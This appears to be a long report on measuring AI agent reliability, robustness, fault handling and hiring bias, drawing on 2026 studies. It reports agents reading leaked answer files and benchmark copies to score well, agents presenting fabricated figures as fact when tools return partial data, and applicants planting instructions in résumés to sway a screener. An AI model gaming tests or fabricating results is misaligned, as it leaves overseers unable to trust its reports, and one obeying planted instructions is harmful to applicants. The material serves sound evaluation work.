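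The team ran each task five times under identical conditions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. For the environment test, a time might change from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, or a field name from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The fault test gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated timeout, server error or similar failure. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

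### What the tests found

On the tracker, two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy and much smaller ones in reliability. Average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. However, results differ rather a lot between the two benchmarks. The table draws on Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and its *Provider* page for Google.

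| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
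| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Comparing raw gains exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because reliability scores start much closer to their maximum. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 cut GPT-5.2's failures by almost half and its shortfall from perfect reliability by about 40%, so accuracy and reliability improved at nearly the same rate. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro halved the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro but removed only about a fifth of the shortfall in reliability. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The evidence for a lag therefore comes mostly from open-ended tasks such as those in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's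 fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier.

Agents tend to choose the same types of action from run to run but carry them out in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency the hardest measure, but in the tracker's current figures the order of actions scores slightly lower, at 0.70 on average against 0.73. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem. Differences in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, complicate this comparison. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers left them on their makers' default settings. Some of the newest models therefore ran with more randomness than the older ones. Customers would get the same default settings, but the difference makes it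 harder to attribute slow progress in consistency to the models themselves.

Agents have improved more at judging their overall success rate than at spotting their own failures. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Staff who checked the newer model's least confident answers would therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes than they would with the older model. On τ-bench, however, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents for their confidence because ordinary customers cannot see the models' internal probabilities. A review on PREreview, a platform where researchers review preprints, objects that the wording of the question can change a model's answer, which would make the scores depend partly on the prompt.

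Simulated faults did little damage, but few of them reached the agent, so this result is weaker evidence of resilience than it appears. Most fault scores are close to 1, and both GPT models in the table scored exactly 1 on τ-bench. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues describe, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls return an error that the agent has to handle. In a task with ten calls, about four runs in five would contain no such error.

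Rewording the instructions did more harm, at least for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy on GAIA when the questions contained typos and abbreviations. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%, and GPT-5.5 lost nothing on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording matters less on τ-bench's airline tasks because few sequences of tool calls make sense there, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start with the wrong web search and never recover.

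The safety scores improved across the period, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2, a difference of perhaps one run. The same review on PREreview notes that these scores depend on a language model's judgments, whose reliability nobody has established.

### Errors in the tests

The Princeton team had to correct its own work in several places. The preprint calculated outcome consistency by dividing the variance between a task's runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracting the result from 1. The researchers used a standard small-sample adjustment that multiplies the variance by *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs. With five runs, any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the program raised to zero. A task with four successes scored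 the same as one with three.

The faulty score actually measured the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* still shows the old scores, which range from 0.31 to 0.77 and are all multiples of 1/26. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The team could have caught it in minutes by scoring an imaginary agent with a known success rate.

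The corrected formula has a drawback of its own, because its result depends on the number of runs. For an agent with success rate *p* on a task, the expected score is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.

With unlimited runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0. With five runs it scores 0.20 on average, and with three runs 0.33, because a few random results often agree by chance. The researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate what the agent would do over many more, which is reasonable as long as every agent has the same number of runs. The paper describes five runs per task, but the current τ-bench accuracies for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and four Gemini models are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks. The same agent would score somewhat higher with three runs than with five.

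Other mistakes gave agents access to the answers. Agents were supposed to receive only the question for each GAIA task, but they could open the task's whole folder, which included a file with the correct answer. The names of attached files also revealed that the task came from GAIA, and in many cases the agent went to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark and looked the answer up. The team removed the answer files, changed the revealing file names, and blocked the common copies of the benchmark. The same audit found faults that hindered agents, including a missing software component that made every task with an Excel file fail. Accuracy figures from the earlier set-up could therefore have been too high or too low.

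The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the verified tasks, and its calibration rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Calibration improved because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency is less sensitive to such errors, since an agent that gives the right answer five times and is marked wrong each time still counts as perfectly consistent.

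The Princeton team found the leaked answers in its own audit, but outsiders caught the mistake in the formula and the errors in the airline tasks because they could read both. A deployer that relies on a vendor's private test lacks this outside check, and should at least ask whether the vendor has run the test on cases with known results.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues accept that improving models would eliminate reliability problems if agents came to succeed every time, since such agents would be consistent by definition and could truthfully claim full confidence. But they argue that agents are a long way from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until then, two agents with equal accuracy can be very different to work with, as the erratic and steady agents are.

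The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, put the figure at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where mistakes are serious. At 99%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day still fails ten times, and no one can predict which requests will fail. They doubt that agents based on language models will reach such rates on their current path. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, although a straight-line extension of the trend would reach perfect reliability in about three years. This is a forecast, not a measurement, and they say they could be wrong. Testing it would also take far more tasks than they had, because by the rule of three, showing even 99.9% reliability requires about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

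*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger models make fewer mistakes per step, though the correlation with size was modest (0.36), and that no model was perfect on any non-trivial task. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would get through 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time. The models did worse than this calculation implies, because their accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and they seldom recovered after a mistake. The paper concludes that every model must eventually fall below any fixed target, but this holds only if agents can't find and repair their own errors.

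A second criticism is that consistency is not always desirable. A programmer may reasonably take the steps to fix a bug in a different order each time, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise deployers to drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with what they need. Similar paths from run to run matter most where an auditor has to reconstruct what the agent did. Including the two measures of the agent's path makes little difference to the overall ranking. Leaving both out would raise the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose order of actions varies a great deal, by about 0.01.

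The researchers have a weaker defence against the criticism that they used only two benchmarks. They acknowledge this as a limitation, along with using only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, which shows that a score on one kind of work is a poor guide to performance on another. Neither benchmark covers medicine or law, so a hospital or law firm could copy the method but would have to write its own tasks.

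### Small samples and newer models

Chance has a large effect on the τ-bench scores because there are only 26 verified tasks, and extra runs of the same tasks help little. If an agent nearly always repeats its result, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 79.5% is about 15 points either way. The outcome consistency scores of GPT-5.2 (0.795) and GPT-5.5 (0.829) differ by about as much as one task can contribute. Rankings of agents with similar scores therefore mean very little. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) is part of a growing literature on this problem, and cites one paper on whether reliability rankings based on pass^k are real and another that advises against the usual confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

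Statistical tests can also help decide whether a change in an agent's behaviour is more than ordinary variation. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's runs before and after small changes to a task that keep its meaning. It measures how well the outputs agree using U-statistics, which average a comparison over all pairs of runs. It compares the paths the agent takes to those outputs using a kernel method, which gives every pair of runs a similarity score. If runs under the original wording resemble one another more than they resemble runs under the new wording, the agent has changed its approach. On three benchmarks, comparing paths revealed far more than single-run success rates did. Minor changes sometimes made an agent's whole strategy collapse even though it had the knowledge to do the task.

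The newest model in the tracker dates from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so its figures can't show whether the gap has narrowed. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, still found uneven reliability on much simpler tasks, in which models answer single questions that need only elementary skills. Such errors matter for agents because misreading one number early in a task can make every later step wrong.

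An equally weighted average of these measures is a poor basis for a deployer's decision about a particular agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person reviews. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum levels instead of an average. Under its draft scheme, a bank states what its agent may do, how independently and under what controls, then tests that claim on the system as installed. If the agent misses a safety minimum, the bank can't make the claim, however well the agent performs on average. A new model, an added tool or wider access to accounts can also void the claim and require the bank to repeat some or all of the tests.

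## Stress tests of robustness and resilience

Running an agent several times under the same conditions shows how consistently it performs. But conditions change in use, as people phrase requests badly, services go down, and some users try to fool the agent. A stress test deliberately creates these disturbances, then measures how much performance the agent loses and how quickly it recovers.

### The procedure

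Testers first write down the conditions the deployer intends the system to work in, such as English-language PDF résumés arriving at up to 120 an hour. They measure a baseline score, apply a disturbance at increasing strengths, plot the score against the strength, and time the recovery once the disturbance ends. They should set the lowest acceptable score before seeing any results.

The résumé screener from earlier passes 160 of 200 qualified applicants and classifies 88% of all 1,000 applicants correctly. Suppose its text-extraction service starts returning some files blank, and the screener rejects every blank file.

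| Files returned blank | Qualified applicants passed | Ratio to baseline | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.00 | 88.0% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.90 | 87.2% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.80 | 86.4% |
| 40% | 48% | 0.60 | 84.8% |

At the strongest disturbance, the screener passes 48% of qualified applicants, down from a baseline of 80%, a ratio of 0.60. Overall accuracy barely changes because most applicants are unqualified, so a tester who scored the screener on accuracy would have reported a reassuring ratio of 0.96.

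Recovery time should include the time needed to correct cases that went wrong during the fault. Suppose 40% of files come back blank for 20 minutes, which at 120 files an hour affects 16 of them. A screener that sets these files aside and can process 150 files an hour has spare capacity for 30 an hour. It clears the backlog in 32 minutes, so it is back to normal 52 minutes after the fault began. A screener that rejects all 16 seems to recover as soon as the service does, but those files still need to be corrected.

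Testers cause faults deliberately because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Testers also need to define clearly how strong the disturbance is. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) raises the chance of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 0.5. Even at 0.1, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault, so agents that take more steps face a harder test. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also records whether a retry can succeed. An agent should retry after a brief timeout, but retrying is useless if the provider has suspended the agent's account.

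After a repair, testers should repeat the identical fault, because otherwise a pass may be due to chance. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's run and replays it with the same fault, so a developer can check whether a fix worked. Of the five agents tested, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

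### Changed inputs

Medical exams are often used to test robustness to changed inputs, because models score very well on them and testers can alter the questions without changing the medical content. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in questions from MedQA, a set based on the US licensing exam, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 63 correct answers to 57 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The published confidence intervals are hard to use because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, although the test had 68 questions.

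The altered question is harder because a candidate who recognises the right treatment can normally stop there, but now has to rule out every other option. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that the change should not affect a model that reasons through the medicine. Without doctors' scores on the same altered questions, nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from weak reasoning and how much from the added difficulty.

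The method can also raise the score of a model that chooses one answer too often. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on several kinds of altered question. One small model, MediPhi, improved on the Polish exams because it chose "None of the answers is correct" too often. Such a test needs control questions where that option is offered but wrong.

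The best model that Lasik and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Part of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. A guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but a guess at the exact set of correct answers from four options is right about 7% of the time, because there are 15 possible sets. Simplifying the instructions and, where possible, restricting output to valid answers raised Meditron3-70B's score on unaltered exams from 17% to 56%. An assurance report should therefore give the exact prompt along with the score.

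Newer models show the same dependence on format. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked twelve models 2,576 questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model without choices, fell from about 90% to about 66%. The two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, lost the most.

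Memorised exam questions probably explain only a small part of the high scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, some of which it perhaps inferred rather than recalled. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they couldn't reconstruct. Patients and doctors don't supply four options, so a hospital that wants free-text answers from a system should test it on them.

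In two studies of health applications, changing how a prompt was presented affected model performance less than adding false content or biased reasoning. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered the scores of small open models by an average of 1.8 points and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's. Adding false content lowered the small models' scores by an average of 6.8 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8.0. In the simulated consultations of *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, spreading a case over several turns changed accuracy by six points at most, but accuracy dropped markedly for all six models when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way.

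Misinformed patients are common, so those two tests are more useful to a clinic than many others. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 medical robustness studies and judged that only 11 used situations that could plausibly occur in ordinary clinical work.

### Failing tools

Agents depend on databases, websites and other services, any of which can fail. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common interface for connecting agents to tools.) The program could return errors, change or delay results, or send nothing. The researchers ran 25 tasks on two open models, one about six times the size of the other, using three software frameworks.

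Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, about 40% of its normal level. Yet about 93% of the disturbed runs still finished, so an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The framework may matter more, but the evidence is weak, and both models come from the same family.

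A language model assigned these scores, and it sometimes gave high scores to the wrong behaviour. In one run, an agent did unit conversions from memory instead of using its conversion tool, and still scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The experiment also measured degradation much better than recovery, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent, and recovery speed can't be measured if the fault never ends.

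Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, separated honest failures from invented answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and designed every task to have another route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs with planned faults, the agents reached the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Results also varied widely with the type of fault.

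| Fault | Correct | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data did the most harm because it looked normal. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To test whether the returned content caused such errors, Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs with misleading partial data, compared with 16% when the tool returned a message that the data was unavailable.

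Rabanser and colleagues made timeouts 30% of their simulated faults and incomplete data, the most dangerous type, only 5%, so their high fault-robustness scores are weak evidence of how well systems handle incomplete data.

Telling agents to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help with partial data, because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing. Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, which used a second model and ordinary code to compare answers with what the tools had returned. Fabrication fell to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But with partial data, fabrication was still 32%, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the tool returned. A simpler safeguard might be for the tool to send the number of rows it should have returned, so the software could check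 whether any were missing.

### Hostile inputs

A vulnerability assessment looks for weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose. The assessors list every way outsiders can get content into the system, including through files it opens and web pages it reads. They consider what an attacker might want and already know, then try known types of attack on each route. They rate the weaknesses by severity and by how easy they are to exploit, and test again after repairs. Even a résumé screener needs this assessment, because an applicant has an obvious motive to hide instructions in the file to make the model give a high score.

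Testing a system only against a fixed list of attacks overstates its resistance, because developers can tune the system to block those attacks, while a real attacker sees what failed and tries something else. Repetition alone also makes a successful attack much more likely. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

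*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with both approaches. The median score on MedQA was 86%. Adding a fixed instruction that more than one option could be correct reduced it to 80%. The researchers then had an AI agent alter questions that each model had answered correctly. The agent could use six kinds of alteration over up to five rounds, and it chose each one after reading the model's earlier replies. For the median model, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

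The difference between the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the agent also had more attempts. An attack that worked 43% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent rounds 94% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing between rounds. The 94% figure is also not a forecast of errors in a clinic. Chang and colleagues classed an earlier version of this study among those that did not mimic real clinical situations, because its prompts were designed to deceive. The result is best read as a warning about fixed tests, and Pan, Jian and colleagues accept that developers could eventually tune their models to these six alterations too.

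### Formal proofs of robustness

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many disturbances, while tests sample only a few. For an input *x*₀, a tester chooses a distance ε and tries to prove that the system gives the same decision for every input in which each value is within ε of the corresponding value in *x*₀. If the proof succeeds, these inputs form the guaranteed region.

A toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. It approves a case if the following score is above zero:

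score = max(0, *a* + *b*) − max(0, *a* − *b*).

At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 1.0. If each input can vary by 0.1, *a* + *b* is at least 0.9 and *a* − *b* is at most 0.3. The score therefore can't fall below 0.6, and the network approves every input in the region. If each input can vary by 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the proof fails. The lowest score in that region is actually 0.4. The bound is too low because the calculation combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, and the two can't occur together. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a system is fragile. The gap between the calculated bound and the true lowest score tends to grow with each layer of a network.

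Exact methods avoid the slack by treating each term as two cases, zero or positive, but a network with *n* such terms can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In 2017 a team at Stanford University proved properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 such terms. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for very small disturbances.

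Another approach adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common decision. It works on larger networks, but its guarantee is statistical. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For 49% of test images, the classification was correct and guaranteed to stay the same for any change within a total distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a standard colour image, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

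ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods. Assessors define the region of inputs, state the property they want to prove over it, and choose a suitable proof technique. The property may be that the decision stays the same, or that the output changes by no more than a stated amount. Part 2 sets no minimum size for the region. A buyer whose vendor claims to have followed it should ask for the region, the property and the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeded.

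Language is much harder to cover with formal proofs. A ten-word sentence with five acceptable alternatives for each word has nearly ten million versions, and nobody has a precise mathematical description of all the rewordings that keep its meaning. Large language models also have far more parameters than the networks these proof tools were designed for. For a résumé screener or an agent built on such a model, formal proof is more useful for checking rules in the surrounding software, such as a rule that no blank file may lead to a rejection. A proof of stability shows only that the decision stays the same throughout the region, so if the decision is wrong for the original input, it is wrong for the rest of the region too.

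### Disturbances nobody thought of

The main objection to stress tests is that they cover only the disturbances someone imagined. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that without a systematic list of failure types, engineers write tests for the failures they happen to think of. A list makes the gaps easier to see, but it may also omit failures that its writers didn't imagine.

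Random generation produces combinations that no tester would have written, such as a scanned two-column résumé that arrives while the database is slow. A long run of random cases without a failure is evidence of a low failure rate, but only for cases like those the generator produces. For example, if the generator never makes a blank file, the run won't show how the screener handles one.

Testers can use field data to find faults they left out. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public software projects. They say that lasting, reproducible faults are over-represented because those are what people report. Their program also leaves out truncated and partial results, the type of fault that led to the most fabrication in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. Users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, so silent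 failures can easily be missing from both the reports and the tests based on them.

A fallback plan is the strongest of these replies because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of a failure. Adel and colleagues suggest disabling a model that can't adapt whenever its rigidity would be harmful, and using it normally otherwise. This requires a way to recognise those situations. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested started only after an error appeared, and it never acted in 224 of 324 runs with partial-data faults. A deployer therefore also needs checks that don't depend on an error message, such as comparing record counts or having staff review a random sample of decisions.

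The fallback needs its own stress test, including a test of its capacity. Recruiters could easily read the 16 résumés held back during a 20-minute fault. If the same fault lasted an eight-hour day, they would have 384 to read.

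## Matched-pair experiments on bias in language models

In a matched-pair experiment, testers change a detail that should not affect the model's decision, such as the name at the top of a résumé, and count how often the decision changes. This differs from a stress test, which makes the task harder.

### Origins in field experiments

Economists developed the matched-pair design to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés bearing distinctively Black or White names. Résumés with White names received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and again found that employers contacted applicants with Black names less often.

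An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so field researchers vary the details and rely on averages over many applications. A language model can read each application in a fresh session, with no memory of the last, so the tester can submit exactly the same résumé under both names.

### One yes-or-no question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to 14 models from eight developers. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

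GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both groups' totals, so the gap in acceptance rates comes entirely from the other 1,396:

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 1,396 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. About 698 should then favour the White name, give or take 19 or so, but 953 did. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the test statistic is

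χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186.

The test statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. The test assumes that all pairs are independent, but the four pairs for each advertisement are related. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

The gap looks small when measured by acceptances and larger when measured by rejections. Because GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, those with Black names still passed about 98% as often as those with White names, but they were rejected roughly a quarter more often. Gao and colleagues call the gap larger than the 1.6 points they attribute to Kline, Rose and Walters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same field experiment, which would make the two gaps about equal. Neither comparison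 is very informative, because real employers are far more selective than GPT-3.5 was in this test.

### Later models and the claimed reversal

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gender test used 48,048 pairs and 13 models. GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten models favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap. The table shows half of the models, and a positive gap means the model favoured White or male names.

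| Model | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35, not significant | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
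| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14, not significant | +0.11, not significant |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap between men and women is large in relative terms. It accepted men about 79% as often as women, just under the four-fifths threshold in US employment guidelines.

A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did, but the differences almost cancelled out. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, which Gao and colleagues could reduce but not rule out by setting the temperature to zero. Submitting each résumé twice under the same name would show how much of the disagreement the names cause.

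Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal across model generations. Their evidence for the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from that model. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé-screening studies of the same 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive race and gender bias while the other found none. Keita and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 is now retired, so researchers can't rerun the experiments to resolve the conflicting results.

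The paper also dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, and reports acceptance rates for GPT-oss-120b of 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test without explaining the difference. Neither problem affects the safer conclusion that, with this prompt, newer models rarely favour White or male names.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The cause is less certain, but like Gao and colleagues, they suspect the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct bias. Testing this properly would require comparing the same model before and after those stages.

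### Scores and combined groups

An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score résumés from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly drawn experience, education, skills and names, so that differences in qualifications would average out. Relative to White men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

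Looking only at race would almost hide this pattern. Black men scored 0.30 below White men, but Black women scored 0.16 above White women, so the average gap is just 0.07. The race gaps that Gao and colleagues report also combine men and women, so they could hide the same pattern.

Even these small differences in average score can affect who passes. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.30 points is equivalent to about 6% of Black men's résumés dropping five points. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men. White women were 1.4 points more likely to pass than similar White men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

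The later, published version of the study added four models from 2024. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), written by the study's researchers, reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below White men. The gender result agrees with what Gao and colleagues found in newer models. The race result fits theirs only if gains for Black women offset losses for Black men, and their published figures don't show whether that happened.

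### Why studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies ask models different questions. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women in the yes-or-no test.

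The versions also differed in pronouns, titles and wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues swapped the two kinds of cue: the wording, and the name, title and pronouns. The masculine wording raised salaries for every model, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised them for three models in the recruiter role but only one in the expert role. They had no detectable effect for GPT-4o-mini in either role, so its pay gap seems to come from the wording. Race gaps varied much more from model to model.

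Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in seven older models. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated women as more qualified, but most offered women less money. The researchers asked each question separately, so one answer could not have influenced another. The salary offers may reflect the labour market, where women earn less, while the hiring decisions may reflect the models' training against discrimination. A company that uses one model for both tasks needs to test it on both.

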